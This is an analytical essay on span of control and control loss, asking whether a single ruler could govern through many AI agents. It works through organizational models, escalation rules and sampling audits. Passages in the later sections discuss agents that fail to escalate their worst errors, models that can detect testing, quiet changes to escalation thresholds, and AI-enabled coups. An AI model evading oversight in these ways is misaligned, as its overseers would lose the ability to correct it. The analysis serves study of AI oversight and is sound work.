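# Span of control and control loss when one ruler directs many AI systems

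## Why one ruler cannot direct a state alone

Span of control is the number of subordinates that one superior directs. The term comes from the study of organizations, where managers and scholars have long asked how many people one person can supervise before the supervision becomes nominal, and it applies to governments as well as firms. A ruler is the one person who holds final authority over a state, whether as dictator or as elected head. No ruler has had enough time to direct a state alone, so rulers have governed through other people, who could misunderstand, delay or refuse an order. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human input, have reopened the question of how much one ruler can direct, because some writers now expect them to do the work of those people.

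A hypothetical ruler who works ten hours a day and divides that time equally among a million officials can give each one 0.036 seconds a day, or about 13 seconds a year with no days off. That is long enough to read a name and a job title. Working sixteen hours a day would raise the yearly total to only about 21 seconds.

The attention bottleneck is the limit that a ruler's time and thought set on how much he or she can decide personally. Herbert Simon's term bounded rationality covers both, since it describes how people decide with limited knowledge, time and computing ability. The bottleneck also limits how many escalated decisions the ruler can handle, meaning those passed up to a superior instead of settled at a lower level. If each of the million officials escalated one matter a year, and the ruler gave each matter ten minutes, the ruler would get through 60 a day, or about 22,000 a year,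 and leave some 978,000 unanswered.

The ruler therefore delegates to a handful of lieutenants, senior human subordinates who hold part of the ruler's authority. Each lieutenant directs subordinates, who direct others in turn. A link is one step in this chain of command, from a superior to the people directly below. Orders travel down the links and reports up them.

### The arithmetic of span and links

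Suppose every superior directs the same number of people, *s*. One link below the ruler there are *s* people, two links below there are *s* × *s*, and after *L* links the bottom layer holds

$$N = s^L$$

people. Turned round, the number of links that it takes to reach *N* people is log *N* / log *s*, rounded up. For a million officials the formula gives the following, with the ruler's ten hours divided equally among those who report directly to him or her.

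| Span (*s*) | Links (*L*) | Superiors between the ruler and the bottom layer | Ruler's time per direct subordinate, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 111,110 | 60 minutes |
| 100 | 3 | 10,100 | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 36 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | none | 0.036 seconds |

The number of links falls slowly as the span grows. Increasing the span tenfold, from 10 to 100, only halves the number of links, but it removes about nine in ten of the intermediate superiors, which is one reason firms prefer wide spans.

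Authors differ on whether they count links or layers. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) counts layers of people, including the top one, so its figure is always one higher than the number of links. In its example, a hundred workers need three layers if each superior handles ten people and four if each handles five. As a rough check on the scale of these numbers, Canbäck noted in his 2002 doctoral thesis on the limits of firm size that no American business then had more than a million employees or more than ten hierarchical levels. Six links, or seven layers, for a million people is within those limits.

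Real spans are uneven. A head of government may have twenty ministers while a tax office manager has eight clerks. The size of the bottom layer is then the product of the spans at each level, and *s* stands for their geometric mean. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper on replacing staff with AI, uses this relation to show that an organization that cuts its depth but keeps the same working capacity must widen its average span. If the state of a million officials removed one of its six links, the average span would have to rise from 10 to about 16. This result is purely arithmetic and does not establish whether anyone can direct 16 people as well as 10.

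### What a wide span costs and what a narrow one costs

A wide span overloads the superior. Fortune (2026), reporting on companies that have reduced their middle management, described a boss who has twelve direct reports instead of six. The boss has less time for each person, and coaching and mentoring are the first things to go. If the boss spent a ten-hour day entirely on subordinates, each would get 50 minutes instead of 100. The load is even greater than this suggests, because subordinates whose work overlaps also need someone to settle matters between them. Ten subordinates form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Few superiors have to watch every pair, but the number of possible disputes grows much faster than the number of subordinates.

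A narrow span avoids this by adding links to the chain of command, but an order can go wrong at each one. Control loss is the part of a superior's intention that is not carried out after passing down these links. Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) builds an economic model on control loss, using a compliance parameter, α, for the share of an intention that survives one link.

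Williamson based his account of control loss on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass descriptions and arguments by word of mouth along a chain. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, names and numbers were usually lost within a few retellings, and some opinions were reversed. Participants were often satisfied with their retellings and believed they had left out only unimportant details. In one series, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. A chain of command should pass on orders more accurately, because officials can keep them in writing and ask what they meant, but some errors will remain because people also misread formal texts.

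In Williamson's account, information is also lost on its way up to the ruler. When an organization adds a layer, the person at the top moves a step further from the facts. That person was already fully busy, so they can take in news of the new parts only by giving up detail about the old ones. Williamson started from a remark by the economist Kenneth Boulding, who thought that the larger and more authoritarian an organization is, the more likely its leaders are to be living in "purely imaginary worlds". Williamson also held that control loss occurs even when subordinates want exactly what their superior wants, and that it gets worse when they do not.

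Each link also adds delay. If a link takes a day, an order takes six days to reach the bottom of the state with a span of ten, and the report on what happened takes six more to return. With a span of 100, the round trip takes six days.

A superior with fewer subordinates can spend more time on each, so less control is lost at each link, but the organization then needs more links, which add losses of their own. Whether total loss rises or falls depends on the organization, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn conclude that either is possible.

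### What AI agents might change

AI agents might widen the span, so that a ruler who could direct ten lieutenants can direct a hundred AI agents and remove three links from the chain of command. They might reduce the loss of control at each link by following instructions more closely than people do or by passing them on more accurately. They might do neither. If they do help, the limit on a ruler's control might disappear, or it might shift to stating what is wanted, checking what was done, or deciding which matters reach the ruler.

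A recent model shows how much turns on one assumption. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, starts from the share of a manager's working time that each subordinate takes up, *c*, so that the largest possible span is 1/*c*. AI lowers that share according to

$$c = f + \frac{c_0 - f}{1 + \gamma K}$$

where *c*₀ is the share before AI, *K* is the amount of AI capability that the firm has, γ is how strongly AI saves managers' time, and *f* is a floor: the time that consequential decisions take and that AI cannot save. Farach has in mind choices between materially different courses that nobody can cheaply try out beforehand, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story.

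For a superior who starts with a span of ten (*c*₀ = 0.1), a floor of one percent of the working day per subordinate keeps the span below 100. The span reaches about 53 when γ*K* is 9 and about 92 when it is 99. With no floor, the same amounts of AI give spans of 100 and 1,000, and the span can grow without limit. For the ruler with a ten-hour day, a one percent floor is six minutes per subordinate. The state of a million officials would then need four links however good the AI became, because three links would require a span of 100. Farach imposes the floor without claiming to know its size, and he states that his numerical exercises are not evidence about firms. The model describes human managers with human workers, and he holds that applying it to a person who supervises AI agents would need a separate test.

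Other models differ even on the direction of the change. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), under some conditions the best span first widens as AI improves and then narrows, because more of the work comes to need expert oversight. Farach cites a 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues in which the span narrows first and widens later. Such models help show what AI's effect on the span depends on, but they do not settle what that effect will be.

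Control can be lost at every link in a chain of command, whether people or AI agents fill the posts. A ruler who directs ten AI agents, each of which directs ten more, has created two such links. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that an AI agent that carries out any request short of a clear violation will pass along a slightly wrong instruction without questioning it, and that in a long chain the error spreads. They also apply the term "span of control" to AI, asking how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many mistakes.

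Telling AI systems what to do also takes attention. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) argues that an organization can add AI workers at will and set them to work at once, but that it remains hard to give each of them something useful to do that fits with what the others are doing. Checking their work can take a lot of time too. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) considers a surveillance system that scans a million people for ten real threats and is right 99 percent of the time. It will flag most of the ten along with roughly 10,000 innocent people. At six minutes per case, reviewing those flags takes 1,000 hours, or a hundred ten-hour working days for the ruler. The ruler will hand the review either to analysts, and so rely on subordinates again, or to another AI system, and then someone has to decide how far to trust that system.

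Some writers argue that AI systems loyal to a single person could replace the soldiers, officials and workers on whom even dictators now depend. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes this case most fully. Sceptics such as Anastasopoulos and Lian answer that human review of the systems' output becomes a bottleneck, that officials will distort the data going in, and that better AI only moves the trade-off elsewhere.

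### The kinds of evidence

No state has yet had a ruler who governed mainly through AI agents, so the evidence is indirect. Organizational theory gives exact relations between span, depth and control loss, but theorists choose the values that go into them, as Farach does with his floor. Archives of past dictatorships record what particular rulers read, signed and left to others. They are the closest evidence for a single ruler's situation, but all of those rulers worked through people.

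Studies of how executives and heads of government spend their days measure inputs to control, such as hours, meetings and direct reports, but not whether anyone carries out their orders. Experiments can change one thing at a time, for instance the number of machines per operator or AI agents in a chain, and measure the effect on performance. However, the tasks are short and nobody in the laboratory is trying to keep power. Records of AI agents in actual use avoid the artificial setting, but they mostly cover ordinary work, where people can check the result against what they wanted.

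Only arguments about future AI directly concern a ruler with an AI workforce. They depend on assumptions that nobody can yet test, about systems far more capable than those in use and about whose orders such systems would follow.

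## How limited attention shifts power to subordinates

Even if every order reached the bottom of the chain of command intact, a ruler would still have to leave most decisions to other people. The organizational scholar Herbert Simon explained why in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). To choose with full rationality, a person would have to list every possible course of action, work out the consequences of each, and know how much they would value the result. In practice, people think of only a few options, know only some of the consequences, and often misjudge how they will feel about the outcome. People whose rationality is bounded in this way look for an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

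On this view, organizations exist because they let people act on more facts and consider more options than one mind can hold. Simon's example was an army major, who does no shooting but decides where the machine gunner will stand and what the gunner's objective will be. The gunner decides the rest. In a unit of any size, officers between the two "transmit, elaborate, and modify" orders from above. The major therefore supplies some of the premises of the gunner's decision but does not make the decision.

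Simon listed five ways in which organizations shape their members' decisions. They divide the work, set standard practices, pass decisions down through the ranks, provide channels of communication, and train members to decide as the organization would wish. Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) describes Simon's book as surprisingly positive about the rationality of organizations. The list helps explain why, because each device spares the superior some thinking by having someone else do it, such as the person who wrote the standard practice or the one who trained the recruits.

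By Simon's definition, a person accepts another's authority when he lets the other's decision guide him without examining its merits. A busy superior can therefore accept a subordinate's authority. An executive does so when he takes a secretary's recommendation on filing cabinets without looking into it, and a ruler does so when he signs a minister's draft unread.

### What an information system withholds

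In his 1971 lecture *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon argued that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He proposed that a new computer or office that handles information saves attention only if it absorbs more of the information others used to receive than it produces, or in his words, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks".

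That test counts only information that people used to receive. An office that reads 500 pages of provincial reports which the ruler used to read, and sends up ten, saves the ruler 490 pages. An office that gathers 10,000 pages of data that nobody had read before, and sends up ten, adds ten pages to the ruler's reading, however good the summary. Simon therefore wanted designers to ask first how much information a system would keep others from having to receive, as *Information and Attention* quotes him. A system can store information so that others need not receive it, or condense it so that it takes less time to absorb. In the passages that Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reproduces, he added that a management information system should aim to cut the time a manager spends receiving information, rather than to bring him everything he needs.

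Herbert Simon gave the example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind on incoming dispatches when world events were busy. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the minister, could read any faster. A ruler who directs many AI agents could repeat this mistake on a larger scale. If a thousand agents each send the ruler one page a day, and a page takes two minutes to read, the ruler needs more than 33 hours a day to read them all.

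Some developers now build Simon's test into AI systems. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats that window as the scarce resource. Its main AI agent splits a research question into parts and gives each to a subagent, which searches the web within its own window. The main agent receives only the subagent's final report, not the steps behind it. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the system scored 68.1, against 43.4 for the model it started from. The gain can't be credited to condensed reports alone, because Lan and colleagues also retrained the model on successful examples of delegation, and the starting model had no method for managing its context.

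A main agent that sees only a subagent's conclusion cannot tell a well-supported finding from an invented one, so Lan and colleagues required subagents to cite a source for every important claim. The main agent can then check the claims, but each check uses some of the attention that the condensed report saved.

According to Caulfield's *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (2018), Simon's discussants at the 1971 lecture saw similar trouble in human organizations. The political scientist Karl Deutsch divided attention into a series of operations in which a person notices that something deserves attention, keeps track of it, interprets it, chooses a response, carries it out and learns from the result. He wanted organizations to tolerate some duplication, so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate a relevant fact. A ruler who delegates only the noticing still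 depends on others for everything that follows, since nobody can interpret a matter that was never raised. The economist Martin Shubik pointed out that excess information can also hide things. He said that anyone can swindle an unwary shareholder by supplying financial details and footnotes that the shareholder does not understand.

### How many AI agents one ruler could serve

Organizations usually sort cases by type: rules cover routine matters, and subordinates refer exceptions to their superiors. Jay Galbraith described this arrangement in *Organization Design* (1974), which builds on Simon's account of cognitive limits. As work becomes more uncertain, exceptions increase until superiors cannot keep up. The organization can then reduce the number of exceptions, for instance by loosening deadlines or giving units everything they need to work alone. Or it can process more of them by investing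 in information systems and letting departments deal with one another directly.

The economist Luis Garicano modeled this in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000). In the model, problems differ in how often they occur, and learning to solve any of them is costly. Production workers learn to solve the common problems because they meet them constantly. Rare problems aren't worth learning for each worker, but they are for a specialist who receives them from many workers and so uses that knowledge all day. The result is a hierarchy in which each layer solves the problems it can and passes the rest up.

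The specialist's time limits the span. If workers can solve a share *F* of their problems, and each problem that they escalate takes up a fraction *h* of the time in which a worker meets one problem, a superior can serve

$$s = \frac{1}{h(1-F)}$$

workers. In everyday units, let *T* be the superior's minutes per day, *d* the decisions that each subordinate or AI agent faces per day, *r* the share escalated and *t* the minutes per escalated case. Then

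$$s = \frac{T}{d \times r \times t}$$

Simon had dismissed textbook rules about the right number of subordinates. One reason no fixed number works, as the formula shows, is that the span depends on how often subordinates need help and how long the help takes.

Suppose an AI agent makes 20 decisions a day and escalates 1 percent of them, and each case takes three minutes of the ruler's time. The agent then uses 0.6 minutes of the ruler's day on average, so a ruler with 600 minutes a day could serve 1,000 agents, far more than the number of ministers in any cabinet. At the same rate, a million agents would escalate 200,000 cases a day, which would take 10,000 hours to handle. One ruler could serve all of them only if the escalation rate fell to 1 in 100,000 decisions.

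The ruler settles 200 matters a day whether directing 1,000 AI agents or a million. With 1,000 agents, that is 1% of the 20,000 decisions made each day. With a million, it is 0.001% of 20 million.

Three minutes per case is also optimistic. In Garicano's model, the cases that reach the top are the rare and difficult ones, so lowering the escalation rate should make the average escalated case harder. If the average case took 30 minutes, the ruler could settle only 20 a day, and the escalation rate for a million AI agents would have to be one in a million. The formula also assumes that the ruler does nothing else and that cases arrive evenly. If they arrive in bursts, a queue of approvals builds up.

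The ruler could add a layer of 1,000 supervisors, human or AI, each overseeing 1,000 AI agents at the original 1 percent. Together the supervisors would receive 200,000 cases a day, and they would have to settle 199,800 of them to keep the ruler's load at 200. This would solve the problem of time by letting the supervisors decide all but one in a thousand of the difficult cases.

Evidence from firms broadly supports the idea that hierarchies exist to make full use of experts' time. In *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, Garicano and Hubbard studied thousands of American law offices in the 1992 Census of Services and found more associates per partner in larger markets, where lawyers specialize more. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey, *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, describes the empirical literature as young but so far supportive. But a law partner can usually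 tell from a client's reaction or a court's ruling whether an associate did well, and an unhappy associate can leave. A dictator cannot reliably judge officials' work this way, and unhappy officials cannot always leave.

The model also includes two ways AI could widen the span of control. AI could give subordinates the answers, so that they settle more cases themselves and escalate fewer. It could also make each escalated case quicker to explain to the superior, which makes it worthwhile for subordinates to ask more often and know less, so decisions move upward. Nicholas Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found this pattern in American and European manufacturing firms in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). Software that gave managers and workers better information was associated with more autonomy for them, while internal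 networks were associated with less. A ruler whose AI briefings cut the time per case from three minutes to one could direct three times as many AI agents, or have the same number send up three times as many cases.

### When the AI knows more than the ruler

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs brought AI into this kind of model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). They start from the version in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (2006), in which people differ in skill. Less knowledgeable people do routine work, and more knowledgeable people, called solvers, help them with the problems they cannot handle. Ide and Talamàs add computing power that firms can turn into AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge. An autonomous AI agent can take either role, but a non-autonomous one can only assist.

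The effect of autonomous AI on the span of control depends on how capable the AI is. Basic AI takes over routine work, and the best human workers become solvers. The remaining workers know less on average, so they escalate more problems and each solver can serve fewer workers. Firms become smaller and less decentralized. Advanced AI takes over much of the problem solving and pushes the weaker human solvers into routine work. They know more than the previous workers did, so they escalate fewer problems, spans widen, and firms become larger and more decentralized.

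A firm in this economy gives each person the post that best uses what they know, and moves down anyone whom AI surpasses. A ruler stays at the top even when AI agents know more about tax, epidemics or artillery. Difficult cases on those subjects then go up to someone less able to solve them. The ruler still has a reason to receive them, because the right answer may depend on what the ruler wants, which expertise in the subject can't determine. The economic models so far don't cover such cases, because they assume that each problem has one solution and that everyone wants to find it.

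### The right to decide and control over the outcome

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate, here a ruler and a minister, must choose among several courses of action without knowing at first what each is worth. At least one would be a disaster for both, so neither wants to choose without learning more.

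By investigating, the ruler learns what every course is worth with probability *E*, at a cost *G*(*E*) that rises with *E*. The minister does so with probability *e*, at a cost *g*(*e*). The ruler's favorite course is worth *B* to the ruler, and the minister's favorite is worth *b* to the minister. Their interests partly overlap, so on average the minister's favorite is worth κ*B* to the ruler, and the ruler's favorite is worth λ*b* to the minister, where κ and λ lie between 0 and 1.

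An informed ruler simply picks the course that he or she likes best. If only the minister is informed, the minister proposes his own favorite and the ruler approves it, because κ*B* is better than nothing and the ruler has no better idea. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The expected payoffs are

$$U_{\text{ruler}} = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\kappa B - G(E)$$

$$U_{\text{minister}} = E \lambda b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g(e)$$

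The ruler always holds formal authority, but the minister determines the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Overload reduces *E* because a ruler with more matters to handle investigates each one less. If a ruler who can properly examine 200 cases a day receives 2,000, the ruler can approve 1,800 unread or give each case 18 seconds. Either way, *E* is close to zero for most cases.

The minister investigates more when he expects the ruler to stay out, because his marginal benefit from investigating is (1 − *E*)*b*. The example below uses *B* = 100, κ = 0.6 and *g*(*e*) = *be*²/2, so his best choice is *e* = 1 − *E*. The ruler's payoff does not subtract anything for the ruler's own effort.

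| Chance that the ruler is informed (*E*) | Ruler's choice prevails | Minister's choice prevails | Nothing happens | Ruler's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 9% | 90.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 65.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 9% | 58.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 59.8 |

As the ruler examines a smaller share of matters, control passes almost entirely to the minister. The ruler is slightly better off examining 1 percent of matters than 10 percent, because a minister whom the ruler hardly ever overrules works harder. Aghion and Tirole concluded that a superior might take on too many subordinates on purpose, since being overloaded makes a promise not to interfere believable.

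AI agents may not need such a promise. If an AI agent investigates just as thoroughly when it expects the ruler to overrule it, with *e* fixed at 0.9, interference doesn't discourage it. Overload then only hurts the ruler, whose payoff falls steadily from 95.4 in the first row to 54.5 in the last.

The size of the loss depends on κ. If an AI agent's favorite course were always the ruler's favorite too, κ would be 1, and a ruler who approved everything unread would still get 90 out of 100. Writers who expect loyal AI to free rulers from their officials are in effect assuming that κ is near 1. They need this to hold on matters the ruler has never thought about, where the ruler may not yet have a wish for the agent to follow. Sceptics can doubt that assumption while accepting that AI agents will be obedient.

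In the model, approving proposals unread makes sense only because the minister's proposals are, on average, better than doing nothing. A ruler who fears a plot cannot count on that and may refuse any proposal left unread. Out of 2,000 cases a day, 1,800 would then be refused. Subordinates would no longer decide those cases, but the ruler would not personally examine any more than before.

People also seem reluctant to give up the right to decide. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening had volunteers play a version of this game for money. Many players who held authority kept it when delegating would have earned them more. They also worked harder than their own interest required, and a large share of subordinates worked less than theirs required. Laboratory subjects lose only a few dollars by keeping control, but the finding suggests that a ruler might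 keep formal authority over far more decisions than he or she can examine, which is when that authority gives the least real control.

### Who sets the escalation rule

An escalation rule specifies which matters subordinates send to the ruler. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E* is zero for any matter that never reaches the ruler, so whoever sets the rule chooses the matters over which the ruler has no real authority. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this form of power in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), arguing that people exercise power both by winning decisions and by keeping some issues from coming up for decision.

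A subordinate who controls the rule can hide a few matters, and he can also make himself look more loyal than he is by sending up the cases on which he and the ruler agree and keeping those on which they differ. The ruler then sees a run of sound proposals, concludes that κ is high, and approves the next batch more readily.

AI agents can produce the same bias without intending to deceive. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies bounded rationality to AI agents and notes that each one continually decides how much money, computation and human attention to devote to a decision. Some agents may have to judge for themselves whether to escalate. Tomašev and colleagues observe that current models tend to be overconfident even when factually wrong. An agent that is confidently mistaken has no reason to ask the ruler, so the ruler may never see some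 of its worst errors.

Someone the ruler has never met may control this setting. If a state has a million AI agents that escalate cases when their confidence falls below a threshold, an engineer who lowers the threshold enough to cut the escalation rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent removes 180,000 cases a day from review. This requires no change in the law, and the 20,000 cases still escalated each day look like a great deal of oversight.

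A ruler can set the rule for which decisions subordinates must refer upward, for example by ordering that every arrest of a senior officer and every payment above a certain sum come to him or her. Software could enforce such an order better than a memorandum could. For important limits, Foster recommends a small, trusted mechanism outside the AI agent that blocks an action until a condition holds, whatever the agent proposes. A payment system that releases large sums only with the ruler's code does not depend on the AI agent's judgment, but it does depend on whoever maintains it.

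Rules about which matters to refer upward work when those matters can be identified by something visible, such as an amount or a name. Even then, people find ways around them. If contracts above 10 million require review, an official can avoid it by dividing a 30 million contract into four of 7.5 million. Other rules depend on judgment. "Refer anything that could cause unrest" lets the subordinate or AI agent decide what could cause unrest, and so returns power to whoever applies the rule. Tomašev and colleagues sensibly suggest stricter control over irreversible actions, but someone still has to recognize that an action is irreversible.

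A written rule about which decisions go to the ruler must also send no more than the ruler can review in a day. Nobody knows beforehand how many of 20 million daily decisions a new rule will send. If the ruler has time for 200 and the rule sends 2,000, somebody has to choose which 200 the ruler sees first, and that person then holds the power the rule was meant to keep for the ruler.

Importance is very unevenly spread across decisions, so a ruler may be content to see only 200 of 20 million a day if those 200 include the appointments, the budget and the army. This is the strongest argument for personal rule through a narrow channel, but it is only partly right, because someone must recognize an important matter when it first appears, a step Deutsch placed at the start of attention. A shortage of one chemical or a quarrel in one garrison may look routine on the day when a decision about it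 would have made a difference.

The ruler's other defense is to check a random sample of settled cases, including those that the rule did not send up. If the ruler checks 100 a day and AI agents misapply his or her wishes in 1 percent of cases, there is a 63 percent chance of finding an example on the first day. If they do so in one case in 10,000, the ruler would wait about 100 days on average for the first example, while the agents made some 2,000 such decisions every day. If the ruler checked 3,000 cases in a month and found nothing wrong, he or she could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 0.1 percent, which would still allow up to 20,000 wrong decisions a day. Sampling is therefore good at catching common faults but poor at catching rare ones, such as the few decisions a plot needs.

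Checking a sample of cases works better on AI agents than on people in one respect. A ruler who checked 100 cases a day among a million human officials would reach each official about once every 27 years, and one official's honesty is little evidence of another's. If a million AI agents all run the same model, every sampled case is evidence about all of them. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, but an AI agent cannot adjust its behavior to a sample that the ruler draws only after the decision.

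Checking sampled cases still takes time from the same 600 minutes. A ruler who spends three minutes on each of 100 sampled cases has half the day left for escalated ones, so a million AI agents could escalate only one decision in 200,000. The file on each sampled case is also written by an AI agent. If the agent misread the situation, the file will contain the same mistake, and a ruler who wants to know what happened in the village or the barracks has to send somebody to look.

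## Williamson's model of control loss across layers

Other people must carry out even the few decisions that a ruler makes personally, and what they do may differ from what the ruler decided. Williamson argued that firms do not grow without limit because such differences build up along the chain of command. His 1967 model uses this idea to derive a formula for the best size of a firm, and part of the formula also applies to states.

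### The model step by step

Williamson gave every superior the same span, *s*, and every link the same compliance parameter, α. The top person is level 1, so an organization with *n* levels has *n* − 1 links from top to bottom, and its bottom level has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ people.

The losses compound, because subordinates can pass on only what reached them. If 90 percent of an order survives one link and 95 percent of that survives the next, 85.5 percent is left. Williamson assumed that nobody further down restores what was lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this as reasonable, since a worker who receives a garbled order is unlikely to arrive at the original.

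Only the bottom level produces anything, and everyone above it supervises. If a worker who did exactly what the top person wanted would produce one unit of output, each worker actually produces αⁿ⁻¹ units, and total output is

$$Q = (\alpha s)^{n-1}$$

An extra level therefore multiplies the number of workers by *s* but multiplies output only by α*s*.

Workers at the bottom earn *w*₀, and people at each higher level earn β times as much as those just below them, with β greater than 1. The wage bill is

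$$W = w_0\sum_{i=1}^{n} s^{i-1}\beta^{n-i} = w_0\,\frac{s^n-\beta^n}{s-\beta} \approx \frac{w_0 s^n}{s-\beta}$$

The approximation leaves out βⁿ, which is tiny. With seven levels, a span of 10 and β = 1.5, it is 17 against ten million. If each unit sells for *P* and uses materials that cost *r*, the firm's profit is

$$\pi(n) = (P-r)(\alpha s)^{n-1} - \frac{w_0 s^n}{s-\beta}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero and rearranging gives the condition for the best number of levels, *n*\*:

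$$\alpha^{n^*-1} = \frac{w_0}{P-r}\cdot\frac{s}{s-\beta}\cdot\frac{\ln s}{\ln(\alpha s)}$$

The left side is the share of the top person's intention that reaches the bottom. A firm should add levels until that share has fallen to the value on the right, which depends mostly on how large a worker's wage is compared with the value of a fully obedient worker's output. Taking logarithms gives the form in which Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of economic theories of hierarchy, states the result:

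$$n^* = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln\alpha}\left[\ln\frac{w_0}{P-r} + \ln\frac{s}{s-\beta} + \ln\frac{\ln s}{\ln(\alpha s)}\right]$$

The formula holds only if α*s* is greater than 1, since otherwise an extra level would reduce output.

Suppose a unit of output is worth 1 after material costs, a worker earns 0.5, β is 1.5, the span is 10 and α is 0.9. The formula gives *n*\* = 5.6. The best whole number of levels is five, which gives 10,000 workers and a profit of 679. Six levels give a profit of 226, and seven levels, with a million workers, lose about 57,000.

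The result is very sensitive to α. At α = 0.99, with the other values unchanged, the formula gives 53 levels and more workers than there are atoms in the Earth. Something else, such as a shortage of customers or workers, would stop the firm long before it reached that size. Control loss limits size in this model only when each link loses a substantial share of control.

### A million officials

A ruler does not sell what officials produce, so there is no price to compare with their wages, and a ruler who can raise taxes may sustain a state well past the size that would ruin a firm. The share of the ruler's intention that survives, αⁿ⁻¹, can still be calculated because it does not depend on prices. For a million officials, the share is as follows.

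| Span and links | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span of 10, six links | 26% | 53% | 74% | 94% |
| Span of 100, three links | 51% | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| Span of 1,000, two links | 64% | 81% | 90% | 98% |

At α = 0.9 with a span of 10, the million officials in a state do the work of about 531,000 fully obedient ones, so the ruler pays nearly two officials for the work of one. Since α is an average over everything that officials do, the 53 percent could result from each official half-following every order, or from officials following some orders completely and ignoring others. The second case would matter a great deal to a ruler who depends on a few orders, such as those to the army.

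The values of α in the table are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any government. Evidence from firms is consistent with Williamson's account but does not provide values of α either. Canbäck, Samouel and Price, in *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, tested his ideas on 784 large American manufacturers, mostly with data from 1998. They found that communication distortion and other costs of bureaucracy were associated with worse performance, and that these costs held back growth more than profitability. They compared firms at one point in time and inferred distortion from indirect indicators, so the study cannot show how much of an order survives a link.

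### Parallel accounts of government

Two economists who studied government reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that small departures from orders add up from rank to rank, until much of what a large bureaucracy does is not what anyone at the top wanted. Downs proposed a "Law of Diminishing Control" in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). The law, which Williamson quoted, holds that the larger an organization becomes, the weaker the control of those at the top.

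Control loss is harder to detect in a government than in Williamson's firm. A firm that loses too much control loses money, and its owner can see that in the accounts. *Inside Leviathan*, Haeffele and Hobson's Econlib article on Tullock's work, explains that without prices and profits a bureaucracy has no clear measure of performance, so supervisors promote people for flattery, seniority and popularity. A ruler in that position may not know whether α is 0.9 or 0.6, and promotion by flattery probably lowers it.

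Downs also held that the harder a top official tries to control subordinates, the harder they work to evade control, as Soviet officials did when Moscow pressed them with orders they could not or would not fulfil. On that view, α depends partly on how subordinates react to their superior, whereas Williamson treats it as a fixed property of the link between them.

### Whether AI would change the span or the loss at each link

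AI could improve a ruler's control by widening the span (down a row in the table), reducing the loss at each link (to the right), or both. Starting from a span of 10 and α = 0.9, widening the span to 100 raises the surviving share from 53 to 73 percent. Cutting the loss at each link from 10 percent to 1 percent instead raises it to 94 percent with the same number of officials. Both changes together raise it to 97 percent.

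Moving down a row is harder than it looks, because a wider span also lowers α. Williamson allowed for this in an extended version of the model, in which

$$\alpha(s) = e^{-ks^2}$$

and *k* sets how quickly control falls as the span grows. If α is 0.9 at a span of 10, it is 0.66 at a span of 20 and about 0.00003 at a span of 100, so a state with three links would carry out practically nothing that the ruler wanted. A milder version, with *s* in place of *s*², still leaves only 4 percent after three links. Mookherjee notes that Williamson's conclusion from the extended model, that larger firms have more levels and narrower spans, seems to depend on the particular formula he chose.

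Two hierarchies can be compared without choosing a formula for how α changes with span. Three links with a span of 100 keep more control than six links with a span of 10 only if α at the wider span is greater than the square of α at the narrower one. If α is 0.9 at a span of 10, it must be above 0.81 at a span of 100.

How AI affects the span and how it affects the loss at each link are therefore separate empirical questions. An AI agent might need almost none of its superior's time and still misread one order in ten, or it might follow orders perfectly but ask for clarification so often that a superior could direct only five such agents.

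Bartlett's subjects had to retell each passage from memory, but AI agents can attach the ruler's exact words to every instruction, so the agent at the bottom reads the original. That removes the loss from copying, but an order also has to become more detailed on its way down. Superiors must turn "end the bread queues" into prices, deliveries and bakery hours, and they can misunderstand the ruler at that stage even when they have the original text.

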